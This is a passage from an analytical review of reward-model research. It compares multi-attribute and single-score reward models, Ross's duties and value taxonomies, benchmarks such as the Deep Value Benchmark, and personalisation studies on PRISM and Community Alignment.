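| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | 68.8 | 71.3 | 72.9 |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 70.3 | 75.1 | 77.4 |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 69.1 | 72.8 | 73.0 |

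The joint model gained about 4 points over the plain single score inside the training distribution and between 2.2 and 9.8 outside it. Across the six tests, the regularised model achieved about two-thirds of the joint model's total gain without any ratings. A model with only one score can therefore achieve a large part of the improvement, though this doesn't prove that joint training works by regularisation.

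The joint model had a bigger advantage when Zhang and colleagues used it to train chatbots. GPT-4o compared the chatbots' answers to 500 requests. When the training data had 40,000 pairs, GPT-4o preferred the chatbot trained on the joint model's overall score 75.7% of the time and the one trained on a plain single score 23.8% of the time.

In a separate experiment, training against a plain single score made answers more complex and verbose, while their helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. Training with the joint model's score raised all five ratings. But the joint model also produced those ratings, so this was not a fully independent test.

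### Comparisons with the same data

To separate the effect of richer labels from the other explanations, researchers have to train the models they compare on the same answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) was the first to do this for ratings and choices. Nvidia researchers collected choices between answers that people had already rated for HelpSteer2, to compare regression on the ratings with Bradley-Terry training on the choices. Their best model combined the two methods and scored 94.1 on RewardBench, ahead of more than 140 others in October 2024. However, the comparison is about which kind of label to collect from annotators, and a model trained on ratings can also produce just one score.

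Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller test in which they derived the preference pairs from the ratings, so the pairs added no information. With UltraFeedback, a model trained only on the ratings scored 50.0 on RewardBench, and one trained only on the derived pairs scored 52.9. When a model was trained on both, each of its two outputs scored about 56. The 6-point gain over ratings alone can't come from richer labels, but it may come from the Bradley-Terry penalty, which trains the model on the comparison it will later have to make. Guessing would score 50 on RewardBench, however, so none of these models performed well.

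In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues also tried averaging the joint model's overall score with its predicted ratings. On RewardBench, the average did slightly worse than the overall score alone, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, for all three datasets where they compared the two. Adding the ratings to the final score seemed to bring no further benefit once they had helped to train the embedding.

A model can also gain from named features without any ratings. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* reports that a model whose score is a weighted sum of sparse features reached 73.6 on RewardBench 2 after training on about 80,000 ordinary pairs. Replacing the feature extractor with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. The features came from 50 million passages of general text, so the improvement reflects a better description of the answers, not more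 detailed human feedback, though that description isn't necessarily closer to how annotators think.

### Finding separate qualities in ordinary pairs

Ratings are expensive, so Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, tried to extract separate qualities from 550,000 ordinary preference pairs. They ran both answers in each pair through a fixed reward model and subtracted the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen one's. They applied principal component analysis to these differences and kept the top 100 directions, each of which gives every answer a score.

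Their mathematical argument for using these directions doesn't work. Reward models are trained to maximize the average of log σ(x), which is approximately −0.69 + x/2 − x²/8 for small values of x. They assume that the differences average zero, so the x/2 term drops out. The remaining expression is largest for the direction along which the differences vary least, whereas principal component analysis looks for directions along which they vary most.

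Some of the directions were still useful. With embeddings from a small Gemma reward model, the first direction scored 73.5% on RewardBench, compared with 73.3% for an ordinary single score trained on the same pairs. The first direction probably did this well because the embeddings came from a reward model, which had already learned to separate good answers from bad ones. Another direction picked the funnier answer 96% of the time, compared with 69% for the single score.

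To combine the directions, Luo and colleagues used a few example choices for each category of the test. Direction i gets the weight

kᵢ = e^(−Lᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−Lⱼ)

where Lᵢ is its average logarithmic penalty on the examples. If one direction has a penalty of 0.3 and another has 0.7, the first gets about 1.5 times as much weight. The researchers used 15 examples per category for RewardBench. They used five for a set of context-specific preferences, in which the better answer might be the funnier one or the more scientifically rigorous one. They also gave the same examples to 100 random directions:

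| Source of embeddings | Test | Single score | Best random directions | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B reward model | RewardBench | 73.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| Gemma 2B reward model | Context-specific | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | RewardBench | 87.1 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | Context-specific | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B chatbot | RewardBench | 75.9 | 77.0 | 83.0 |
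| Gemma 2 9B chatbot | Context-specific | 74.6 | 63.0 | 79.6 |

The 18.6-point gain in the second row looks like strong evidence for separate qualities, but the single score didn't get the five examples. Random directions that did get them achieved 13.4 points of the gain. Most of the improvement there came from learning which criterion applied, and principal components made better use of that information than random directions did. They had a clearer advantage with the chatbot's embeddings, where random directions did much worse than the single score on context-specific preferences. (The text of the paper describes gains of 7.8% and 26% over the single score for the chatbot, but these match the gains over random directions.)

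Luo and colleagues also tested a model with many trained outputs, giving it the same examples. With the Gemma reward model, it improved on the single score by less than a point, apparently because its outputs were too similar for different weights to matter.

For any one criterion, the weighted directions add up to a single direction, which gives a single score. The experiment is good evidence that a fixed score can't serve people who want different things from an answer. A reward model given the criterion as part of the request might work as well as Luo and colleagues' method, but they didn't compare the two.

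### Rubrics and written critiques

Developers can also write a rubric, a separate list of criteria for each request. A language model grades an answer on each criterion, and the combined grades become the reward. For the question about the locked flat, a rubric might give 3 points for a method that would open the door, 2 for recommending a locksmith, and −4 for instructions that would help a burglar. The lock-picking answer would get 3 − 4 = −1, and the locksmith answer would get 2. The reward is a fixed weighted sum of duties, and the rubric's author chooses the weights instead of estimating them from people's choices. A stricter rubric might use a non-compensatory rule, such as setting the whole reward to zero if an answer is dangerous, but it would still produce one number per answer.

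A judge can read the whole rubric and give one overall grade instead of adding up points, which is closer to how Ross thought people reach a verdict. Clifford and colleagues ran the nearest test of the two approaches. Once they had improved the principles, reading them as a whole did only slightly better than counting votes.

Some newer reward models write a critique of both answers before choosing one. Training usually rewards them for picking the answer people preferred, whatever the critique contains. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these critiques with ones human annotators had written for HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller model trained specifically to judge answers. In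 one example, a model correctly preferred an answer about the French Revolution for its structure and called both answers accurate, but the human critic had rejected the other answer for its historical errors.

These percentages are rough. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each model's critique, including its own, made the same main points as the human one. It was right about 92% of the time in a check of 49 examples. A critique also counted as flawed if it gave a good reason the human critic hadn't mentioned, which is likely to happen if answers differ in several ways that matter.

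The researchers then changed the reward to 0 for a wrong choice, 1 for a right one, and up to 2 for a right choice with a critique that matched the human one. Two models trained this way chose the preferred answer more often than the same models trained on the choices alone. The preference pairs were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that richer labels help. It also suggests that people's stated reasons contain information about their choices, although the annotators' critiques may leave out the real reasons for those choices.

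### Values left over from pretraining

A reward model learns from annotators, but it starts as a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma models, and found traces of that starting point. They had each model score every item in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

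Earlier work found that a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, favoured "Freedom". The pattern held across 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement relatively higher, and Gemma-based models did the same for words about relationships. For positive questions, Llama-based models also ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and purity higher. The original language models already showed the same difference on achievement and relationships before preference training.

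Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In other runs, removing most of the gap took about 100,000 pairs. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that much training data.

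The annotators' choices were the same, so those choices can't explain why one model rates fairness higher than another does. ArmoRM and the decomposed models have the same problem, because all their outputs depend on embeddings from a pretrained language model. A large weight on care could partly reflect Google's or Meta's pretraining text, and a researcher would have to repeat the analysis with several base models to check. The inherited leanings may matter less in ordinary conversations, because one-word answers to such broad questions are unusual and preference pairs provide little information about them.

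Some kinds of regularisation may preserve these leanings. The regularised single-score model in Zhang and colleagues' tests keeps the language model's ability to write. Other researchers used this method to train Llama and Gemma reward models, whose values still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues say more targeted experiments are needed to establish whether the regularisation was responsible.

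## Tests that start from a list of duties and values

Most of the qualities that reward models score separately, such as coherence and verbosity, aren't duties. Some researchers instead start with a list of duties and values drawn from moral theory, then test whether it accounts for human judgments or for what language models learn from choices. A list fixed in advance is easier to prove wrong, because nobody can add a duty later to explain a choice that doesn't fit.

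### A model that lists considerations

Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (*Value Kaleidoscope*, 2024) collected 31,000 situations that people had submitted to Delphi, an AI system that gives moral verdicts. GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties that might bear on each situation, and marked each as supporting the act, opposing it or possibly either. If the act is lying to protect a friend's feelings, honesty opposes it and the friend's well-being supports it. In the prompt, which appears in an earlier version of the paper (2023), the researchers asked for every value people might hold, even conflicting ones.

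The result was 97,700 values, 49,000 rights and 71,600 duties. The duties come in 12,800 different wordings, so this collection is very different from Ross's list of seven duties.

Three crowdworkers checked each consideration in a tenth of the data. All three accepted 91% of the considerations and agreed with 87% of the labels for support or opposition. They could also add anything GPT-4 had missed, but did so only 0.35% of the time. This low rate is weak evidence that the lists are complete, since adding a consideration takes extra effort. In addition, 613 Americans from varied backgrounds rated the considerations for 100 situations, and their ratings did not differ significantly between demographic groups.

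Sorensen and colleagues then trained a smaller language model, Kaleido, on the dataset. Given a situation and a consideration, Kaleido estimates how likely the consideration is to be relevant, and how likely it is to support or oppose the act. To get a verdict on an act a, the researchers add these up:

V(a) = Σₖ R(k, a) × V(k, a)

Here R(k, a) is the relevance of consideration k, and V(k, a) is its direction. Suppose that for the lie, honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and a 95% chance of opposing it, while the friend's well-being has a relevance of 0.8 and a 90% chance of supporting it. Support totals 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.765, and opposition totals 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.935. Opposition is 55% of the combined total, so the model's output is narrowly against the lie.

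This model weighs each duty by its relevance. It judges each act only by the considerations that apply to that act, so it also amounts to a single score.

But relevance is a poor substitute for weight. In Ross's example of breaking a trivial promise to prevent a serious accident, the promise and the accident are both relevant. Each could get a relevance score near 1, and adding the scores would then leave the two options nearly tied, although hardly anyone would hesitate to break the promise.

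The sum also depends on how finely the list divides considerations. For driving at the maximum speed of the road, Kaleido lists only efficiency in favour. Against it are safety, the right to safety, the right to life, rule-following, law-abiding behaviour and the duty to follow traffic laws. These are arguably two considerations, safety and obeying the law, counted three times each. If the maximum speed means the speed limit, the last three don't count against it. The researchers remove near-duplicates by comparing the texts, but these remained.

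### Whether the scores predict human judgments

To test the relevance scores, Sorensen and colleagues had 18 people judge each of 700 considerations. The correlation between Kaleido's score and the share of people who found a consideration relevant was only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on model size, and the largest model did worst. Kaleido had learned to recognise which considerations GPT-4 would list for a situation, which isn't quite the same as what people find relevant. If the 700 all came from GPT-4's lists, most of them were probably relevant, which would also lower the correlation. Kaleido was much better at labelling considerations as support or opposition, and people accepted those labels about 92% of the time.

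The researchers also compared the summed verdicts with human judgments of whether acts or statements were acceptable. The percentages of correct verdicts were:

| Source of the judgments | Always guessing the most common answer | Kaleido's sum | Kaleido's sum, recalibrated | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 63.1 | 64.4 | 69.3 | 82.9 |
| ETHICS | 51.6 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
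| Moral Stories | 50.0 | 75.4 | 76.2 | 86.5 |
| Social Chemistry | 46.7 | 48.2 | 63.0 | 78.0 |

Delphi, which goes from the description of an act to a verdict without listing considerations, did better than Kaleido every time. But Delphi had trained on human judgments of this kind, while Kaleido had not, apart from a small regression that adjusted its outputs in the recalibrated version. So we can't tell from the gap whether listing considerations helps or hurts. Kaleido got more than three-quarters of the verdicts right on ETHICS and Moral Stories without such training, which suggests that the considerations are informative.

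Sorensen and colleagues also expected people to disagree more when some considerations support an act and others oppose it. They measured this split with entropy, which is 0 when the whole total falls on one side and highest when the total is evenly divided. For the lie above, entropy is 0.69, almost the maximum for two outcomes. On MoralChoice, a set of 1,367 scenarios labelled as either ambiguous or clear, an entropy cut-off of 0.42 classified 81% correctly. On Social Chemistry, entropy correctly classified 70% of acts as controversial or uncontroversial.

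A single score could also capture this, because with two outcomes, entropy depends only on how close the verdict is to 50-50. Any single-score model that predicted 45% support for the lie would have the same entropy. The test didn't include such a model, so it can't show that the list of considerations was needed. The human data are also indirect, because Social Chemistry's annotators estimated what share of people would agree with a judgment. The test used only the extremes of these estimates, leaving out acts between 50% and 99%.

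### The Deep Value Benchmark

Ashkinaze and colleagues used a list much closer to Ross's. Their Deep Value Benchmark covers six of his duties and five values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz: security, conformity, tradition, universalism and benevolence. They dropped gratitude because it was unclear what a grateful AI assistant should do. They also reworded the duties to suit AI systems. For example, beneficence became maximising the total good, which sounds closer to Moore's view than to Ross's.

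The benchmark tests what a language model infers about a person from a series of choices. In one item, an invented user is choosing between AI assistants for legal work. There are four examples, and in each of them one assistant avoids harm and sends frequent updates, while the other corrects past errors and gives feedback only when necessary. The user always picks the first kind. Then comes a new choice:

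- Assistant A avoids harm, but gives feedback only when absolutely necessary.
- Assistant B corrects errors and gives frequent, detailed feedback.

If the user cares about non-maleficence, A is the better guess. If the user just likes frequent updates, it's B.

The examples can't settle which. Let d be the weight the user gives to avoiding harm over correcting errors, and s the weight given to frequent over minimal updates. In every example, the chosen assistant leads by d + s. In the new choice, A leads by d − s. Suppose the examples imply that d + s is 3. Then:

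- if d = 3 and s = 0, the user picks A 95% of the time
- if d = 1.5 and s = 1.5, the user picks A 50% of the time
- if d = 0 and s = 3, the user picks A 5% of the time

All three versions fit the examples equally well, and more examples of the same kind would never distinguish them. In the experiment, increasing the number of examples to 40 made almost no difference.

Nine language models answered about 105,000 such questions. Overall, they followed the duty or value 30% of the time and the superficial preference 70% of the time. In follow-up tests on a smaller set of questions, the researchers had the models reason step by step, or told them to go by the user's underlying values. The percentages of answers that followed the duty or value were:

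| Model | Plain question | With step-by-step reasoning | Told to go by values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40 | 37 | 44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37 | 30 | 36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35 | 21 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34 | 30 | 37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27 | 23 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 20 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24 | 19 | 30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 23 | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23 | 21 | 27 |

The models did worse when they reasoned, apparently because their explanations kept mentioning the superficial features. Among the duties and values, tradition did best, at 51%, followed by universalism at 42%. The two lowest were fidelity and self-improvement, which both come from Ross, unlike the top two. All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

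The wording of the items probably explains part of the result. The instructions for writing them banned naming the duty but not the superficial preference. In the legal item, nearly every example uses the word "updates", while avoiding harm is described as avoiding pitfalls, risks or mistakes. A model that looks for repeated words will therefore find the preference for updates before the duty to avoid harm.

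Following the duty also may not be the right answer, as Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge. Some users do just want frequent updates. People did well on two easier tasks. When told which value a user preferred, they predicted the matching choice 91% of the time, and when told which duty and style each option stood for, they matched them up 98% of the time. But language models did just as well, at 95% and 99%. People did not do the main task, which requires working out the value from the examples, so there is no human score to compare with the 30%.

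No person made any of the benchmark's choices, so it provides no evidence about how people weigh duties. It does show how little a preference pair can reveal about the reason for a choice. If the more helpful answer is usually also the longer one, as in the lock example, a reward model could learn to prefer either helpfulness or length. A model whose only inputs are Ross's duties would pass the benchmark easily, but only because it cannot represent a liking for updates, so it would be wrong about every user who likes them.

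### Labelling real pairs with 66 values

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its models. They then searched six preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and Community Alignment, for pairs in which one answer clearly followed a value better than the other. They could assemble 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values, but the other 17 were too rare to reach that number.

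The researchers wanted to know how training a model on one value changes its behaviour on others. They trained four language models on each of the 49 values separately, using a method that adjusts the model directly from preference pairs, without a reward model. They also trained versions on synthetic examples of good behaviour. They tested every version on 11,188 scenarios in which two of the 66 values conflict.

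For each value, they measured how far training had moved the model towards or away from it. If a is the share of scenarios in which the original model followed the value, and a′ is the share after training on a different value, the effect is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the share rose, and G = (a′ − a) / a if it fell

Suppose a model follows a value in 40% of scenarios. If training on another value raises this rate to 70%, G is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, because half of the possible improvement has happened. If the rate instead falls to 10%, G is −0.3/0.4 = −0.75.

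Similarities in the model's internal activity predicted these effects better than similarities between the values' descriptions. For each value, the researchers recorded how the model's internal activity differed between answers that supported the value and answers that opposed it, then compared these differences across values. The best such method reached a correlation of 0.45 with the effect of one value on another, compared with 0.05 for the descriptions. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because a similarity is the same in both directions, while training on one value can affect another more than the reverse.

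In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a model on 64 sets of six values. When the model represented a set's values similarly, the trained behaviour tended to hold up better against inserted text that went against the training (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the descriptions of the values didn't reliably predict this.

Liu and colleagues used the labels to build the training sets and didn't test how well they predict which answer annotators chose, so the study can't show whether people weigh these 66 values. But the spillover between values is a problem for anyone who wants to build a list of duties into a chatbot, because duties that are listed separately may not stay separate once a model has learned them. The same kind of spillover would appear if pairs chosen for one value also tended to differ on another, much as the legal item mixed harm with updates.

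### Spreading a judgment over ethical theories

*Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026) includes Ross's theory as one of 15 theories grouped into three broader categories: consequences, character and duty. It describes a dilemma by three numbers that add up to 1, showing how strongly the dilemma involves each category. The paper's system named the right theory for 88.89% of test cases.

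The system predicts which theory a case illustrates, not what anyone decided, so this isn't a test on human choices. The researchers started from real posts on internet forums but used the language model DeepSeek to write more cases where they had too few. DeepSeek also supplied the three numbers. Leaving those numbers out lowered accuracy to 85.56%. The reported percentages are all consistent with a test set of 90 cases, in which the drop would be three cases.

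### Ross's duties and human judgments

The machine-ethics programs based on Ross came closer to fitting his duties to people's judgments. According to Dyoub and colleagues, three programs learned a relation called "supersedes", which holds when one action is preferable to another. These were MedEthEx, which learned from experts' judgments; EthEl, a similar program for elderly care; and an earlier program.

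A later system goes beyond a weighted sum. According to *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018), it learns several clauses, each of which sets a minimum lead for every duty. An action is preferable if its leads over the alternative satisfy at least one clause. Negative minimums are possible, so an action can fall slightly behind on one duty and still win. Suppose there are two clauses:

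- the action is at least 2 points safer, however helpful it is
- the action is at least 1 point more helpful and at most 1 point less safe

Like the annotator in the earlier example, someone who follows these clauses ignores a one-point difference in risk but not a two-point one. They can therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a pattern no single score can fit. The programs show that such rules can be learned, but not that people follow them.

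Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, used Ross's duties, along with rights, Schwartz's values and Moral Foundations Theory, to predict people's answers to opinion surveys. They used 5% of the answers from 22 demographic groups to build a profile of how strongly each group expressed each value. A language model with the profile in its prompt then predicted each group's most common answer to other questions. Compared with a prompt that only named the group, the profile raised accuracy from 51.2% to 55.7% for one model, from 56.6% to 59.1% for a second and from 56.8% to 59.1% for a third.

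The prompt that only named the group contained none of the survey answers, so some of the gain may come from giving the model those answers in any form. The main results also don't separate Ross's duties from the other three systems, so they could be the same even if his list added nothing.

The most direct test on individuals used a list of principles from medical ethics instead of Ross's list. Page (2012), in *The four principles*, asked 94 psychology students in Australia to compare six principles in pairs, without reference to a particular case, and calculated the weight each student gave to each principle. The average weights were 0.25 for non-maleficence, 0.16 each for confidentiality, justice and autonomy, 0.15 for beneficence and 0.12 for truth-telling. Ross, too, usually put non-maleficence ahead of beneficence.

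The students had already rated how ethical an action was in each of four medical dilemmas. In one, a doctor's right to confidentiality conflicts with possible harm to future patients. If people apply fixed weights, those who care most about confidentiality should judge this case differently from those who care most about preventing harm. But students' ratings of the case had a correlation of 0.07 with the importance they gave confidentiality and 0.01 with the importance they gave non-maleficence (avoiding harm). Across all the principles and dilemmas, the correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.12, and none was statistically significant.

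With 94 people, a correlation has to be about 0.2 to reach significance, so Page could have missed a weak relationship. The weights were also noisy, because the students' comparisons were about three times as inconsistent as this method usually allows, although leaving out the most inconsistent people didn't change the average weights. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people apply one set of weights everywhere.

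Page's result is easier to reconcile with Ross, who thought the balance between duties had to be judged in each case. Page also suggests that the details of a case may change how much each principle counts. But the result would look the same if the students had ignored the principles altogether. She didn't estimate weights from the judgments themselves, though that might have worked better, and she had no single-score model for comparison.

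### The missing experiment

No study appears to have fitted both Ross's duties and a single score to the same data on people's choices and compared the results. One may exist, since the literature is spread across philosophy, psychology and computer science. The closest studies are by Ashkinaze and colleagues, who used Ross's duties but had no data on human choices, and by Page, who had data on human judgments but did not use Ross's list or test a rival model.

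The experiment wouldn't be especially difficult to run. One group of people would choose between pairs of answers, and another group would rate each answer on Ross's seven duties without knowing the choices. Researchers could then predict held-out choices with a weighted sum of the ratings and with an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs. If the weighted sum did nearly as well, or better with only a few hundred choices, his list would contain most of what annotators care about.

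A weighted sum is itself a single score, so that comparison alone wouldn't show whether people weigh duties in a way a single score can't represent. To test that, the researchers would need a third model that compares two answers duty by duty, and sets of three answers for which the models make different predictions, such as those where counting duties ranks the answers in a circle. They would also have to write many of the answers themselves. In the seven chatbot datasets that Movva and colleagues analysed, no feature concerned keeping a promise or making up for a wrong, so existing pairs could provide very little evidence about two of the duties Ross cared about most.

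## PRISM and Community Alignment: do the weights differ from person to person?

People who recognise the same duties may still weigh them differently. One annotator might nearly always prefer the answer that explains lock-picking, while another prefers the one that suggests a locksmith. A model fitted to everyone's choices would average their preferences. To look for such differences, researchers need to know who made each choice. PRISM and Community Alignment include this information, but Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data don't.

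### The two datasets

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to an anonymous ID and a profile of the rater. The 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, first described themselves, their values and how they wanted AI systems to behave. Each participant then wrote an opening message and rated answers from up to four chatbots on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, *PRISM-X*, 2026). The conversation continued with their highest-rated chatbot, which gave two answers to rate at each later turn. The chatbots had instructions to keep their answers under 50 words, so length should affect the ratings less here than in most preference data.

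In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argued that PRISM's answers were too alike to reveal how people's values differ. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers expressing different values, and found that people's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same questions in English, nearly all of their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression.

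To test how much this similarity between answers matters, Zhang and colleagues had a judge based on GPT-4o relabel PRISM's comparisons as if the annotator cared about only one value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on these labels hardly moved towards that value. Fine-tuning did move models towards it when one language model had written the answers in each comparison together, with an instruction to represent diverse values. The researchers used the same instruction to produce answers for Community Alignment, where people choose the best of four.

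| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 | 5 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| People judging the same answers | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

### Shared directions and personal weights

With 19 or even 67 choices, nobody can estimate thousands of separate weights for one person. *LoRe* (2025) proposed a low-rank model, in which everyone shares a few reward directions and each person has their own weights on them:

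r_u = e · V · w_u

Here e is the embedding of a request and an answer together, and V contains the K shared directions. Multiplying e by V gives the answer K ratings. The list w_u contains person u's weight on each rating, and the weighted sum is that person's score for the answer. The difference between two answers' scores is then the input to the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose there are two directions, help and safety, and the lock-picking answer leads the locksmith answer by 2 on help and trails it by 3 on safety. For someone who weights help at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, its weighted lead is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5, so the model predicts a 62% chance that they choose it. For someone with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the weighted lead is −1 and the chance is 27%. The model still gives each answer a single score for each person, and it differs from an ordinary reward model only in letting that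 score vary between people.

The directions also needn't correspond to duties. If we replace help and safety with their sum and their difference, and change the first person's weights to 0.5 and 0.2, all of that person's scores stay the same. We therefore can't tell from choices alone which pair of directions is right.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each person's weights into two parts:

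w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The first part, w̄, is the same for everyone, and δ_u is person u's departure from it. If the two people above were the whole population, w̄ could be 0.55 for help and 0.45 for safety, and the first person's δ would be 0.15 for help and −0.15 for safety. Setting every δ to zero leaves one score for everybody, which gives the lock-picking answer a 44% chance. Comparing the full model with this reduced one shows how much the personal weights add. LoRe requires each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, but Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) allows negative weights, so one person can dislike what another likes.

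### What the personal weights added

Eldagla and colleagues took their embeddings from a version of Skywork, a single-score reward model. From Community Alignment, they used 200 people who had made choices in English, with a median of 225 preference pairs each. With five or more directions, the average held-out accuracies were:

| Model | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Skywork's own score | 64.0% |
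| LoRe | 60.8% |
| RBD | 67.0% |

LoRe did worse than the model it started from because it memorised its training pairs, predicting 99.5% of them correctly. RBD, which penalises large weights, was 3 points more accurate than Skywork. Removing its personal part changed its accuracy by −0.07 points (standard deviation 0.19), which is indistinguishable from zero. The entire gain therefore came from the shared part, an ordinary single score adjusted to the new data.

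Removing the penalty on personal weights made no difference, so the penalty doesn't explain this result. Including only the 37 people with at least 250 pairs made no difference either. The researchers also fitted the shared part to 140 people and then learned personal weights for the other 60. The shared score alone predicted 66.6% of the new people's choices. Adding personal weights lowered this to 65.4% when they were learned from five pairs and to 66.1% when they were learned from 50.

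In PRISM, a score fitted to one person also predicted that person's choices no better than a score fitted to somebody else. *PEBS* (2026) provides independent evidence that much of what a model can learn from PRISM is common to its participants. A single reward model trained on 1,113 participants predicted 64.0% of the choices of 278 others. This doesn't show how much better a personal model could do, because the noise ceiling is unknown when only one person judged each set of answers.

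The dataset seems to matter more than the person. In a separate fit, the shared score learned from Community Alignment predicted 70.5% of held-out choices in that dataset. The shared score learned from PRISM predicted only 59.8% of the same choices, fewer than Skywork did.

### Could the method have missed real differences?

To test whether the method could detect personal differences, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial people with known preferences, such as liking confident answers and disliking creative ones. In 37% of the distinct pairs of answers, at least two of these people disagreed about which was better. One shared score correctly predicted 52% of held-out choices, compared with 91% for a separate score for each person.

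They also planted a difference in PRISM's real answers. They picked a direction in the embeddings, removed the existing preference along it, and gave two groups of people opposite preferences along it. With 15 pairs per person, accuracy was 0.54 before they planted the difference and 0.83 after. PRISM therefore has enough data per person to reveal a difference of this kind.

However, the planted difference was very large. The weakest signal Eldagla and colleagues added was half the size of the typical difference between two answers, and the two groups had exactly opposite preferences. Real people probably agree about most answers and differ slightly on a few considerations. The artificial preferences were also fixed directions in the embedding, which is the form the model assumes. Someone who wants caution in medical advice but not in travel advice might not fit that form. Eldagla and colleagues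 accept that they could have missed weaker or differently encoded preferences.

### The error behind LoRe's higher figures

*LoRe* had reported better predictions both for people in the training data and for new ones. Eldagla and colleagues couldn't reproduce its accuracy, and traced the difference to the code that prepared the data. The code stored each chosen answer as ordinary text but each rejected answer as a Python list, so the rejected answers reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around them. A model could use the brackets alone to tell which answer was chosen, in the held-out pairs as well as the training pairs.

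When both answers were in the same format, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the same as the base reward model's. According to Eldagla and colleagues, private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates that the error affected the published results.

### What the shared score contains

Even if everyone has the same weights, those weights could still cover several duties. Eldagla and colleagues tried to find out what the shared score rewards by having Claude write pairs of answers that differed on one concept at a time. They then measured how closely the shared direction aligned with each concept's direction. It aligned significantly with seven of the 11 concepts, including helpfulness, factuality, confidence and formatting. Safety and a general concept called "values" both had cosines of about 0.030, just short of the 0.031 threshold that a random direction would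 exceed about 5% of the time.

This is poor evidence for or against any particular duty. The directions for safety and values were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.98, so the method barely separated them. The directions also depended on which language model had written the examples. For repetition, examples from two models gave directions that pointed partly opposite ways.

The shared direction isn't well determined either. Fitting it separately to two halves of a larger group of 941 people gave two directions with a cosine of only 0.37. Yet the first half's direction predicted the second half's choices almost as well as the second half's own did (67.0% compared with 67.2%), so very different weights can evidently give nearly the same predictions.

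### Other attempts to personalise

Kirk and colleagues tested whether people prefer a chatbot trained with personal weights. They trained one chatbot on PRISM's pooled choices and another that also received a personal signal, built from shared components weighted separately for each participant. Two years after the original study, 530 participants returned and talked to these two chatbots, an unadapted one, and one whose prompt described the user, without knowing which was which. They preferred the two trained chatbots to the others, but the personal weights brought only marginal gains over pooled training.

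Two years is long enough for some preferences to change, which could hide a benefit. Kirk and colleagues also point out that training on pooled choices can personalise a chatbot indirectly. People with different tastes tend to ask different questions, so a model can learn which answers suit which requests without any information about who is asking. The shared part of RBD may benefit in the same way, since its embeddings include the request.

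*P-GenRM* (2026) reports better results for personalisation. On a benchmark drawn from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, its personalised reward model improved on the best earlier one by an average of 2.77% with a smaller language model and 1.99% with a larger one. But P-GenRM is also a different kind of model that generates text to reach its scores, so its lead over earlier methods doesn't show how much the personal information contributed. Eldagla and colleagues used a better test, removing that information and leaving everything else the same.

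### A personal weight on one feature

*What's in My Human Feedback?*, the study by Movva, Milli and colleagues that broke preference datasets down into named features, did find a benefit from personal weights on Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues let the effect of each feature vary between annotators, following a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ. A larger τ means that people differ more. The features that varied most were:

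| Feature of the answer | β | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 |
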